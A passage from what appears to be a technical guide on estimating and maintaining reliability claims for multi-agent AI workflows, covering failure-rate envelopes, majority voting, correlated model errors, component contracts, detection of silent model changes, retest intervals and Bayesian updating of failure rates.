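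Suppose an agent passes all 20 tests. A tester whose prior is equivalent to ten earlier tests with one failure would estimate a failure rate of 1/30, or 3.3%. A more pessimistic tester, whose prior is equivalent to ten earlier tests with five failures, would estimate 5/30, or 16.7%. These two estimates are the ends of the envelope. After 2,000 tests without a failure, it would run from 0.05% to 0.25%, because the evidence would outweigh both priors. Unlike a confidence interval, an envelope doesn't account for chance in the sample, so the true rate can lie outside it.

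Tunctürk and colleagues first sort the inputs into types of similar difficulty and find each agent's envelope for each type. They then write down which combinations of failures make the system fail. For three agents that answer the same question and a program that takes the majority answer, the formula is

system failure rate = v + (1 − v)F

where v is the probability that the voting program itself fails, and F is the probability that at least two of the three agents fail. The last step is to average the results for the different input types, weighted by the operational profile. The low ends of the agents' envelopes give the low end of the system's envelope, and the high ends give its high end.

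If three agents each fail 10% of the time, independently of one another, a majority of them will fail 2.8% of the time. If the voter that combines their answers fails 1% of the time, the whole system fails 3.8% of the time. Using more agents could make a majority failure less likely, but the system's failure rate can never fall below the voter's.

Agents that share instructions or a data source may fail together, so the calculation of F includes a common-cause fraction, γ, which is the share of the strongest agent's failures whose cause makes all three agents fail. If the strongest agent fails on 4% of inputs and γ is 0.25, all three agents fail from a shared cause on 1% of inputs. The method treats the remaining failures as independent. If γ is 1, the vote can't be more reliable than the strongest agent.

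The operational profile can be a range too. Suppose 20 of the last 100 documents were credit notes and the tester gives the prior the weight of two documents. The expected share of credit notes then lies between 20/102 and 22/102, or 19.6% to 21.6%.

### Three models reading hazard statements

The test case is a pipeline that looks up the hazard statements, such as "highly flammable liquid and vapour", that the European Chemicals Agency lists for a substance. One agent finds the substance's page, another turns it into images, and a third reads the statements from them. Tunctürk and colleagues gave the reading step to three models and added a program that keeps each statement that a majority of the models report. An answer counts as correct only if the whole set of statements matches the agency's record.

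Each model read the saved pages for each of nine substances ten times. Three of the 270 calls failed for technical reasons. Two substances have one hazard statement and the other seven have several. The researchers assumed that substances with several statements would make up 80% of real requests, and that the voting program would fail 0.1% of the time.

| Configuration | Wrong, one statement | Wrong, several statements | Envelope for the failure rate |
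|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini alone | 0 of 20 | 0 of 70 | 0.05% to 3.61% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash alone | 0 of 18 | 7 of 69 | 8.22% to 12.63% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B alone | 0 of 20 | 30 of 70 | 33.90% to 37.69% |
| Vote, calculated from the three agents | – | – | 3.57% to 6.20% |
| Vote, measured | 0 of 20 | 1 of 70 | 1.20% to 4.99% |

The calculated envelope for the vote lies almost entirely above the envelope for GPT-5-mini alone. On substances with several statements, Gemini failed about 10% of the time and Qwen 43%. If those failures are independent, both models fail on about 4.3% of these requests, and the formula treats each joint failure as two wrong votes against GPT-5-mini's right one. GPT-5-mini made no mistakes in the actual runs, so adding the other models could only introduce errors, and the vote was wrong once.

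Voting still protects a buyer who doesn't know which model is best. Someone who picked one of the three at random could expect a failure rate of about 14%, more than twice the upper bound calculated for the vote. But Tunctürk and colleagues advise comparing a voting system with its best member, because a firm that decides against voting can use that model instead. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models also did worse than the best single model, scoring 84.3% against 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but when models were wrong, they usually chose the same wrong answer.

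If the voting program in the hazard pipeline failed 5% of the time instead of 0.1%, the system's calculated envelope would rise to between 8.3% and 10.8%. That is about the same as Gemini alone, so the vote would lose most of its advantage over even the middle model. A program that only counts votes should fail far less often than 5% of the time. But some workflows use another language model to merge free-text answers, and testers would have to measure that model's failure rate.

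The one wrong vote followed a failed call to Gemini, which the formula doesn't account for. The other two models then had to agree on each statement, and Qwen omitted one. Without Gemini, the vote can be no better than Qwen, which was wrong on 43% of requests with several statements. But the formula is too pessimistic when two models each omit a different statement. It counts this as a failure, although the vote keeps both statements.

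### Why nine substances are weak evidence

About 90 calls per model provide less evidence than 90 independent tests would, because the models mostly repeated their own mistakes. Qwen got three substances wrong every time, and all of Gemini's failures came from a single substance. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted substances instead of calls, the envelope for GPT-5-mini widened to 0.4% to 33.5%, and the calculated envelope for the vote widened to 4.8% to 40.7%. These ranges overlap so much that the data can't show which option is better.

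The data also can't show whether the models fail independently. If they did, Gemini and Qwen should both have failed in about three runs, and there were none. But Gemini failed on only one of the seven substances with several statements, and Qwen on three, so there was a 57% chance (4/7) that they would have no failed substance in common.

The calculated and measured envelopes for the vote overlap, which is mildly encouraging. But both come from the same calls, so the comparison checks whether the formula roughly describes those runs, not whether it predicts new ones. The substances were also chosen ad hoc, and the models may have memorised the public classifications. The tests cover only the reading step. If the first agent found the wrong page, all three models would read it, and their agreement would not be evidence that the answer was correct.

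Tunctürk and colleagues present the case as a demonstration rather than a finding about these models. Allowing the share of single-statement substances to be anywhere from 5% to 35%, instead of exactly 20%, widened the vote's envelope from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points. Most of the width came from the limited evidence about the agents, so testing more substances would narrow it more than refining the profile would.

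### Measuring the failures that agents share

Raising γ from 0 to 1 moved the top of the vote's envelope only from 6.2% to 7.2%, because γ is a fraction of the strongest agent's failures and GPT-5-mini had almost none. Shared causes can matter more than this small change suggests, since the formula has no term for a cause that affects only the two weaker models, such as a page layout that both misread. If Qwen had failed every time Gemini did, the vote would have been wrong on about 10% of requests with several statements, more than double the 4.3% expected under independence.

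For two agents with failure rates p and q, and a correlation r between their failures, the probability that both fail is

pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the example of two agents with failure rates of 10% and 5%. Both fail on the same input 0.5% of the time if their failures are independent, and 5% of the time if the failures overlap as much as possible. Even a moderate correlation of 0.3 gives 2.5%, five times the independent figure.

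Choosing models from different families may help less than buyers expect. Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers to read the internal activations of 15 open-weight models as they judged whether statements were true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. How often both models are wrong also depends on each model's own error rate, which varied widely from pair to pair. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors.

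With three or more agents, knowing exactly how often each pair fails together isn't enough to determine how often the workflow fails. Suppose three agents each misread 10 of 100 invoices, and every pair has exactly two failures in common. A majority vote gets two invoices wrong if all three agents fail on the same two, but six if each pair shares a different two.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that the rate at which every model fails at once limits any system that chooses among the models' answers, and that pairwise correlations can't reveal this rate. All 67 models in one of Chen's tests failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. Testers should therefore give all the agents the same cases and count how often each combination of agents fails together.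 Data from shared cases can be good enough to forecast new results. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), a model of shared errors fitted to the votes of 28 language models predicted the losses from voting on cases that weren't used to fit it.

A checker needs a slightly different test, because it may be worst at spotting the errors its partner tends to make. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes dividing the checker's miss rate on its partner's errors by its miss rate on errors from an independent source. Suppose a checker misses 20% of the errors a tester plants in invoices but 60% of the errors the invoice reader makes, a ratio of 3. If the reader makes errors on 5% of invoices, 3% of invoices get past the checker with an error, rather than the 1% you would estimate from the planted errors. Ghanem cites evidence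 of the same problem from before language models. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 programs written independently to the same specification failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

These tests need an answer key, which a live workflow usually lacks. As a partial substitute, Gorbett and colleagues describe asking two models separately about opposite statements, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both statements, they must have made the same mistake. Counting these cases gives only a minimum number of shared mistakes, because it misses cases where both models consistently give the same wrong answer and so never contradict themselves.

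### What component tests and whole-system tests can establish

Tunctürk and colleagues argue that tests of individual agents can support a claim about the whole system, provided that someone models how the agents' outputs combine. But Mirto and colleagues, who reviewed 262 papers on validating agentic systems, argue that results for single agents generally can't predict coordination failures, and that testers must examine how the agents behave together. Reid and colleagues also treat interaction between agents as a separate source of failures.

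The 262 papers don't prove this. Mirto and colleagues counted the kinds of evidence the papers offer without judging its quality, and they label their recommendations as interpretation. One reviewer selected the papers, which were all public by the end of March 2026. The counts do show, however, that of the 47 papers mainly about multi-agent systems, 36 contributed benchmarks and none contributed an assurance case, the general form of a safety case.

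The case for calculation weakens as agents interact more. The three models in the hazard pipeline never see one another's work, so a short formula covers most of what can go wrong. In other workflows, agents delegate tasks, remember earlier cases and change shared data. Mirto and colleagues give the example of an inventory agent and a delivery agent that issue conflicting shipping instructions. Testing either agent alone wouldn't reveal the conflict, and a formula would include it only if someone had thought of it.

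Memory can also carry errors between tasks. HIP-LLM treats tasks as independent, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues say that this assumption fails for agentic workflows in which one task affects the next through memory or tools. If an invoice agent saves the wrong tax rate for a supplier on Monday, it may misread every invoice from that supplier for the rest of the week. A failure rate from tests that each start with a blank memory would not include such a run of errors.

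| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of every agent on the same cases | Each agent's failure rate, and which failures coincide | What happens when agents pass on errors, delegate or share memory |
| Calculation from a failure formula | An estimate for the system under stated assumptions, and which part matters most | Any route to failure missing from the formula |
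| End-to-end tests | The success rate of this arrangement on this mix of inputs | Causes, rare combinations and other arrangements |
| Fault injection (planting errors on purpose) | Whether the workflow catches a particular fault | How often that fault occurs |

End-to-end tests are the best evidence for a workflow's overall success rate, because they include interactions that nobody predicted. They are also expensive, because showing a low failure rate takes hundreds of runs. Calculating the overall rate from the success rates of individual agents can draw on thousands of cheaper tests and can show which agent to replace.

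The two methods are most useful together if the tester records the calculated rate before running the whole workflow. Suppose the calculation gives a success rate of 94% to 96%, but the workflow gets only 340 of 400 invoices right, or 85%. That is too low for bad luck to explain, so the formula must leave something out or the tests of the agents must have used easier invoices. A close match would make the formula more credible, though the formula could still omit a rare disaster.

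Who can run an end-to-end test depends on who controls the agents. A wholesaler that runs every agent can test them all together. If a supplier runs one of the agents, the two firms need to agree on a joint test. On the open internet, the wholesaler can test its own agent against simulated partners, but the results cover only the partners it thought to simulate.

### Rules for combining claims

Developers may release new versions of an AI system every week, too often to write a new safety argument each time. In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao (2026) proposes that software assemble the argument instead. Each claim becomes a data record with a property, a description, a metric, a value, links to the evidence and the conditions of the test. The software then applies three kinds of rules to these records.

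A propagation rule updates a claim when a component changes. Zhao's example is a chatbot with a knowledge base of 8,000 documents that are 95% accurate. Someone adds 2,000 documents that are 80% accurate, and the rule calculates the weighted average, 92%. That is the accuracy of the whole knowledge base, but if half of users' questions concern the new documents, the accuracy users experience is 87.5%.

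Some changes require a different claim. A developer may have established that a dataset contains no personal information, but training a model on it raises the question of how much the model has memorised. Zhao's rule therefore replaces the yes-or-no claim about the data with a score from tests that attack the model.

An aggregation rule combines components that work side by side. For two voting models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6, Zhao suggests using the lower score as a conservative value for the pair. The lowest score isn't always conservative, though. Suppose three agents each get 90 of 100 invoices right, and each pair fails together on a different set of five invoices. The majority is then wrong on 15 invoices, so the vote scores 85%, lower than any agent's 90%.

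A dependency rule makes one claim conditional on others. In Zhao's example, the chatbot can be certified as "truthful" only after checks on the accuracy of its data and on how well it finds the relevant documents. These checks are necessary but not sufficient, because software that ran only these two would certify a chatbot that finds the right document and misquotes it.

Such rules can reliably block a release when evidence is missing, but they can't correct a weak inference. A competency record that uses them should therefore state each rule and explain why it suits the property it is applied to.

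### Contracts between steps

Engineers have a stricter way to combine components, the assume-guarantee contract. It specifies what a component assumes about its input and what it guarantees about its output if the assumption holds. Two steps fit together only if the guarantee of the first covers the assumption of the second. Here are invented contracts for three of the wholesaler's agents:

| Agent | Assumes | Guarantees |
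|---|---|---|
| Invoice reader | The document is a one-page printed PDF in English or German | The supplier, date, currency and total match the document, with a minus sign for credit notes |
| Bank-details agent | The email appears to come from the supplier | The database holds the account number from the latest email |
| Payment agent | The account in the database belongs to the supplier | Each approved invoice is paid once, to that account |

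The bank-details agent guarantees only that the account number matches an email, but the payment agent assumes that the account belongs to the supplier. This gap let the fraudster redirect a payment. Anyone can find it by comparing the two contracts, without running either agent.

Contracts also let a tester calculate a minimum success rate without assuming that failures are independent. The tester gives each step correct inputs, drawn from the mix of invoices the workflow will process, and measures how often the step breaks its guarantee. In the worst case, as with the ten 95% steps, no two steps fail on the same invoice, so the minimum is 100% minus the sum of their failure rates. This minimum doesn't hold if the tests used easier invoices, or if one step can affect another in a way the contracts don't cover, such as overwriting a shared file.

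In many agent workflows, nobody has written the contracts down. Mirto and colleagues point out that natural-language messages and the meaning of a tool's output serve as contracts instead, and these can change without anyone noticing. For example, if an online tax service starts returning totals without tax in a field that used to include it, the number still passes a format check because its format hasn't changed.

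The platform ceiling that Hsu and colleagues propose works similarly. The Profile of each agent built on the platform refers to the platform's claim, so the limits don't have to be proved again. If that claim turns out to be false, the claims of all the agents that rely on it become void.

### What to add to a workflow's record

Besides delegation rights, Hsu and colleagues want the Profile of a multi-agent system to describe how the agents connect and communicate, and how credentials pass between them. The evidence above supports four more fields, on shared dependencies, the combination rule, end-to-end tests and fault injection. The entries here are invented:

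| Field | What it should contain | Entry for the invoice workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Which agents and tools exchange what, and what each assumes and guarantees | Three readers feed a vote, then supplier matching, a tax check and payment; matching and payment use the same supplier database |
| Delegation rights | Who may give which tasks to whom, and who may create agents | The coordinator may assign matching and tax checks; no agent may create another |
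| Credential flow | Who holds each access right and whether it can be passed on | Only the payment agent holds the bank token, and it can't pass it on |
| Shared dependencies | Models, data, instructions and tools that several agents rely on | Two of the three readers use the same model; all three have the same instruction text |
| Combination rule | How several outputs become one, what happens if an answer is missing, and how often the rule fails | Two of three readers must agree on every field; if one doesn't answer, a bookkeeper decides; 0 errors in 3,000 test votes |
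| End-to-end tests | Number, source and results of complete runs | 371 of 400 randomly chosen invoices correct from email to payment; lower bound about 90% |
| Fault injection | Which faults testers planted, where, and what happened | 50 credit notes changed to positive totals after the vote; the tax check stopped 31, the payment limit stopped 8, and 11 led to a payment |

The wiring and credential fields should also show what the agents can do together. Hsu and colleagues want the record to list any combined actions that no single agent could take, and the points at which a control could stop those actions.

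Comparing vendor names isn't enough to find shared dependencies. Two vendors may build on the same base model or train on the same public data, and two different models may receive the same faulty instructions. Ghanem's list of things to compare also includes the method of checking and the standard that the check uses. If a reader and its checker both follow a specification to ignore minus signs, they will agree on every credit note and get each one wrong. A program that compares totals with the supplier's statement of account would have a different basis for its answer.

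Fault injection should cover missing answers as well as wrong ones, since a missing answer caused the only wrong vote in the hazard pipeline. Hsu and colleagues also recommend scenarios with outdated data, hostile instructions hidden in documents, and failures of communication or delegation between agents. Mirto and colleagues warn that a planted fault can spread through planning, tools and memory until its effects can be only partly traced, so testers need full logs of each run.

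The tester can estimate how often credit notes reach payment with the wrong sign by combining the fault-injection entry with earlier results. Credit notes make up 20% of the wholesaler's documents. If the vote gets the sign wrong on 35% of them, as the single reader did, 7% of all documents leave the vote with this error. The later steps let through 11 of the 50 planted errors, or 22%, so about 15 documents in every 1,000 would lead to a wrong payment.

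## What puts a record out of date

The estimate that 15 in every 1,000 of the wholesaler's documents lead to a wrong payment depends on particular agents, documents and tests. It can go out of date when the system changes, people use the system differently, the test stops being informative, or somebody discovers something new about an unchanged system.

### Changes in the system, its use, the test and what people know

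Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, got worse in spring 2026, although customers who used the same models through the API noticed no change. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the problem to three changes in the product around the models. On 4 March the company lowered the default effort setting from high to medium. On 26 March it released an update meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the agent kept losing the reasoning behind its earlier actions. On 16 April the company added an instruction to write less. It had undone all three changes by 20 April. In the meantime, a record of Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code went out of date, while one based on API tests stayed accurate.

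A change of users can also put a record out of date. In August 2026 OpenAI made a version of GPT-5.6 Luna the default for free ChatGPT accounts. Before then, Luna's uses included Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The system card for the August release contains OpenAI's first published tests specifically for users under 18, on subjects such as eating disorders and age-restricted goods. OpenAI had also changed the model, but even an identical model would have needed such tests, because coding results don't show how a model handles conversations with teenagers.

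The same card includes a test that has become too easy. OpenAI had chosen 63 hacking challenges that an earlier model, GPT-5.3 Codex, seldom solved. A near-final version of the August GPT-5.6 Sol scored 97.06% on them. That score is still accurate, but the next model could score only slightly higher, even if it were much better.

Sometimes a record goes out of date only because people learn something new. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that 187 research papers had used "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers of access to well-known models. They checked 24 endpoints (addresses through which customers reach a particular model) at three resellers, and 11 failed a test of the model's identity. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's own service, but only about 37% through the resellers. The identity test is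 probabilistic, so a failure doesn't prove that a reseller swapped the model. But anyone whose record relies on tests run through such a service now has reason to doubt which model they tested.

### Which changes void a claim

The Agent Reliability Profile has a validity window, which is one month in both of the draft's examples, and an invalidation list of changes that end the claim sooner. Hsu and colleagues want the list to distinguish three effects, but they give examples of only one:

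| Effect on the claim | Examples in the draft | Invented example for the invoice workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Void | A new domain, a more consequential class of action, removal of a critical control, a new owner, new delegation paths between agents, a model or harness change that can alter tested behaviour | The payment agent gains permission to change bank details |
| Partial retest | None | The reader must also extract the purchase order number |
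| No effect | None | The monthly usage report gets a new layout |

They leave open which changes need a full evaluation and which need only limited retesting. This is hard to decide because almost any change to a harness can alter tested behaviour. For example, Anthropic's instruction to write less looked like a matter of style and passed several weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. An owner therefore needs some evidence to put a change in the "no effect" row.

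OpenAI only partly retested its August release. The company uses three tests to judge whether a model reaches its "Critical" level for biology, and the majority decides. Two results were below their thresholds, so OpenAI skipped the third test, which couldn't have changed the verdict. That reasoning is sound for the verdict, but it leaves the August model without a score for the skill the third test measures. OpenAI also skipped its tests of AI self-improvement, because the August Sol had performed much like the July version on several tests of intelligence. That argument is weaker, since models with similar general scores can still differ in one skill.

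*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a stricter rule for new model versions. Under this rule, the firm suspends the agent at once, discards the record of its normal behaviour and revalidates the agent. Agents in the top two risk tiers get no waivers.

### When thousands of claims rest on one platform

A single breach can void the Profile of every agent on a shared platform, because those Profiles all depend on the platform's own claim. Suppose a bank has 2,000 agents on a platform that is supposed to keep every session within its authorised data, and one session reads another department's payroll. The bank loses all 2,000 Profiles, although only one agent was involved in the breach. This is harsh but logical, because all the agents relied on the barrier that failed. Hsu and colleagues point out that a shared fault, such as a template that grants too much access, would be present in every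 agent at once without appearing in any of their Profiles. The bank needn't switch off all 2,000 agents, because a void Profile means the evidence no longer supports the claim, not that the agent is dangerous. An agent that handles only public data could reasonably keep running.

Ordinary updates should have narrower effects. The draft requires platforms to track which agents depend on which components, so if 140 agents use a currency converter, a new version should affect only those 140 Profiles. Elsewhere, the draft says any material change to the platform's substrate voids everything built on it. The two rules are compatible if "substrate" means the software that enforces the limits for all agents, but the draft should define the term.

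Recovery can take fairly little work. Once the platform has passed its tests again, it can generate new Level 1 Profiles mostly automatically from its own settings. Agents with Level 2 or 3 Profiles may also need new tests.

### One name, several models

An invalidation list works only if somebody learns of the change, and a model can change without changing its name. On 6 August 2026 OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna under the same names. The July versions stayed in Codex and in ChatGPT's Work mode. A subscriber could therefore use two different models called GPT-5.6 Sol, one in Chat and the other in Codex.

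OpenAI's card distinguishes the July and August versions of GPT-5.6 Sol by month of release. On biology prompts with both peaceful and harmful uses, 91.1% of the July version's responses met the safety standard, compared with 94.5% of the August version's. A record that says "GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026" is still ambiguous if the month could be the test date, because someone who tested Codex in August tested the July version. The record should state the release, the product and the test date separately. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI plans to retire GPT-5.6 Sol from Chat, Work and Codex on 23 December, with some exceptions. After that, most users won't be able to repeat the tests in those products.

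Some model names are designed to be reassigned to different models over time. OpenAI pointed the name "chat-latest" to a new model snapshot on 7 October and again on 24 November, according to its *Changelog* (2026), which recommends the GPT-6.2 family for production use instead. *ContextEcho* (2026) reports that Mistral also changes the models behind its "-latest" names, and does so without notice. The paper therefore gives the dates on which its researchers collected results from each model.

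Customers can avoid these moves by pinning a version, which means requesting a dated snapshot. But providers eventually withdraw snapshots. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* set a shutdown date of 23 July 2026 for several snapshots from March 2025, so a customer who pinned one at release could use it for about 16 months before having to test a replacement. Pinning the model also doesn't stop the harness from changing, as the Claude Code case shows.

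A dated name may not guarantee that the model stays the same either. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment with a GPT-4o snapshot dated August 2024. An effect that averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The researchers checked that the procedure and model name were the same, and concluded that OpenAI had changed the model without announcing it. That is possible, but eight results of exactly zero could also come from a fault in the test software.

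### Noticing a silent change

The most direct check is to rerun a regression set, a fixed collection of cases with known answers. Suppose version 2.3 of the invoice reader got 1,164 of 1,200 invoices right and version 2.4 gets 1,152. Both versions read the same invoices, so the owner can compare their results invoice by invoice. Suppose version 2.4 fails on 16 invoices that 2.3 got right and succeeds on 4 that 2.3 got wrong. If the versions were equally good, each of these 20 changes would be as likely to go one way as the other, and a split of 16 to 4 or worse would occur only 0.6% of the time. If the two totals had instead come from separate samples, equally good versions would show a drop this large about 9% of the time.

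Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, applied this method to benchmarks with 25,282 questions in total. When they reran an unchanged model, or moved it to hardware or software that should have made no difference, between 1.3% and 2.8% of its answers switched from right to wrong or the reverse. A few switches therefore don't show that a provider has changed anything. When they made a small Llama model store part of its working memory less precisely, accuracy fell by 0.79 percentage points, and the test left hardly any doubt that the decline was real.

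They also report a drop of 0.3 points in a larger model, but that result is less certain. They raise an alarm if any of three related tests gives a result that would occur by luck less than 5% of the time, so the false alarm rate could be as high as 15%. The strongest of the three results for the larger model would occur by luck 2.5% of the time.

To save money, Kübler and colleagues cut a 12,032-question benchmark nearly in half by removing the questions that the model always got right or always got wrong. The shorter version still detected 86% of the switches in one compressed model. It is suitable for detecting change, but it leaves out the easiest and hardest questions, so it can't be used to estimate a success rate. An owner needs a separate, representative test for the success rate in the record.

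Accuracy can also stay the same while an agent's behaviour changes. *RADE* (2026) suggests measuring the share of requests for which the type of outcome differs between versions:

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here g is the outcome for request x, such as answering, declining, asking a person or taking an action. If the new version of a payment agent pays 12 of 400 invoices that the old one referred to a bookkeeper, D is 3%. All 12 payments may be correct, but the agent now does more without approval, which could undermine the claim about its autonomy. D does not count changes in content, such as a different amount on a payment that both versions make, so testers also need to score correctness. *RADE* recommends a fresh set of cases alongside the fixed one.

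Cheaper methods test for any change in a model. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent models the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the possible next tokens, or pieces of text. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the researchers compared averages. They queried 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No provider confirmed a change. Of the four that the researchers contacted, two didn't reply and two declined to give details.

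In controlled tests with deliberately altered models, the method scored 0.915. This is the chance that it ranks a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one, where guessing would score 0.5. It isn't an error rate for any particular alarm threshold. Checking one endpoint every hour would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for a method based on benchmark questions, which scored 0.878. But only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, reveal the probabilities the method needs.

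*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for detecting changes to a model from its output alone. The method searches for prompts on which two tokens are nearly tied as the most likely output. The model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other, but even a tiny change to its weights tends to break the tie. The method scored 0.90 in controlled tests, and hourly checks cost about $2.20 a year.

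Testing with a single prompt would often raise false alarms. If two tokens are exactly tied, three requests to an unchanged model return the same token 25% of the time, which makes the tie look broken. The researchers therefore used five prompts where they could. If the prompts behave independently, all five would mislead this way only about 0.1% of the time. They also counted a change only if it lasted at least four days.

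The newer study monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found changes at eight. The provider Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them. On 29 January, the company began redirecting requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. Eight changes in 23 days amount to about 2.4 per endpoint per year, compared with 0.86 in the earlier study. The newer study deliberately chose cheap endpoints, which may partly explain the difference.

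Neither method shows whether a model has become worse at reading invoices. The wholesaler could use one as a cheap alarm and rerun its regression set whenever the alarm goes off.

Automatic checks don't catch everything. In the Claude Code case, users complained before Anthropic's tests found anything. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff had been using different builds from customers. It also reports that one user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files and found that the agent had shifted from studying code first to editing it straight away. Complaints from several users are therefore a good reason to retest, even if every scheduled check has passed.

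### Tracing one change through five agents

When a component changes, its owner can work out which claims depend on it. Suppose the wholesaler's workflow has five agents, which read invoices, match suppliers, check tax, maintain bank details and make payments. The reader and the tax checker run on the same model, and its provider releases a new version. The claims here are invented:

| Claim | Connection to the new model | Status |
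|---|---|---|
| The reader gets at least 96% of printed invoices right | Runs on it | Void until retested |
| The tax checker stops at least half of credit notes with the wrong sign | Runs on it | Void until retested |
| The reader and tax checker rarely fail on the same invoice | Both run on it | Void until both are tested on the same invoices |
| The matcher finds the right supplier for 99% of correctly read invoices | Receives the reader's output | Survives if a spot check finds no change in format |
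| The bank-details agent records the account number from the latest email | None | Survives |
| The payment agent can't pay an account changed in the past 14 days until a person has phoned the supplier | None; ordinary software enforces it | Survives |
| The whole workflow gets at least 90% of invoices right | Contains it | Void until complete runs succeed |

The claim about the matcher can still hold with a new invoice reader, because it covers only invoices that were read correctly. But if the new reader writes "Mueller" where the old one wrote "Müller", the matcher may fail on a name that a person would accept. Checking fifty sample handoffs would probably reveal a difference this common.

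The trace can miss claims if the list of dependencies is incomplete. For example, if the bank-details agent uses a vendor's email tool that runs on the same model, the agent's claim also needs a new test, but the wholesaler may not know this. The savings can also be smaller than those in the table, because almost any change requires complete runs of the workflow, which are often the most expensive test.

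### How often to retest

As an alternative to a list of triggers, Hsu and colleagues mention revoking every Profile after a set number of days unless its owner renews it with fresh information. This protects against changes that nobody notices. If changes occur at random, at the earlier study's average of 0.86 suspected changes a year, an endpoint has about a 7% chance of changing within a month and a 58% chance within a year. Automatic expiry achieves little if the owner can renew by signing a form, so renewal should require at least a run of the regression set. A firm that runs a downloaded model on its own servers and controls every update could reasonably choose a longer interval.

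Frequent tests can become too expensive to continue. Chauvin and colleagues cite a project that tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Agents cost more to test. *AgentAssay* (2026) puts a single trial at $0.01 to $1.00 in API charges and proposes stopping each test as soon as the evidence is clear enough.

A firm can estimate a sensible interval by adding the yearly cost of testing to the expected loss from changes it hasn't noticed yet:

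yearly cost = 365C/T + λdT/2

C is the cost of one test, T the number of days between tests, λ the number of harmful changes a year, and d the loss per day until the firm notices one. On average a change goes unnoticed for half the interval, if every test detects it. The total is lowest when

T = √(730C/(λd))

Suppose a test of 400 complete runs of the invoice workflow costs $400, one harmful change occurs each year, and it causes 30 extra errors a day that cost $20 each to correct. The best interval between tests is then about 22 days, or seven days if each error costs $200. Testing at the best interval would cost about $13,000 a year in the first case and $42,000 in the second, including expected losses from unnoticed changes. Daily tests would cost $146,000 a year. A cheap alarm for silent changes would justify a longer interval, because the firm would no longer rely only on scheduled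 tests to detect them.

The formula doesn't suit losses that a firm can't reverse or afford even once, such as a large payment to a fraudster. If an agent can make such payments, it is safer to suspend it after any known model change and have bookkeepers do its work until the tests are complete. An agent that only drafts ledger entries for a bookkeeper to check could keep working during the retest.

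## How to revise a record when new evidence arrives

A scheduled retest, a customer's complaint or an outside audit may show that a record needs changing. The record's owner can handle all of them with the same procedure:

1. Log the evidence: what happened, when, who reported it and where the raw files are.
2. Check that it concerns the version, settings and kind of task in the claim.
3. Re-estimate the success or failure rate, or recheck the argument that the evidence affects.
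4. Decide whether the claim stays, narrows, widens or goes.
5. Publish the change and the reason for it.
6. Keep the old version where readers can find it.

Logging comes first because an owner who starts by deciding whether a failure counts will tend to lose the failures that look like exceptions.

Test conditions need checking even when a test has kept its name. Anthropic uses a test called VCT to measure how well models answer virology questions that include images. For the release of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, Anthropic updated the test's software to support newer models' effort settings and reported older models' scores on the updated version. Mythos 5 went from 0.56 to 0.59 and Opus 5 from 0.59 to 0.55, which reversed their order. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, slightly above Mythos 5's old score but slightly below its new one. Anthropic considers these differences too small to matter.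 Without the older models' new scores, readers could easily have mistaken the effect of the software change for an improvement in the model.

### Updating a failure rate

Take an invented agent that turns the wholesaler's emailed orders into entries in its order system. A failure is an order with a wrong item, quantity or address. Before any tests, the owner treats every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After f failures in n trials, the average of the possible rates, weighted by how probable each one now is, comes to

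(f + 1) / (n + 2)

| Evidence | Calculation | Estimated failure rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tests, 4 failures | 5/202 | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| The same, plus 1,000 real orders with 40 failures | 45/1,202 | 3.7% | 4.7% |
| New version: the 1,200 old trials at one-fifth weight, plus 100 tests without a failure | 9.8/342 | 2.9% | 4.5% |

The real orders raised the estimate by half but hardly changed the upper bound, because the extra data also reduced the uncertainty. No row supports a claim that the agent fails on at most 4% of orders, but all three support a claim of at most 5%, so a new estimate doesn't always require a new claim.

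In the last row, the owner counts the 1,200 old trials as 240 and their 44 failures as 8.8. If w is the weight of the old trials, the general formula is

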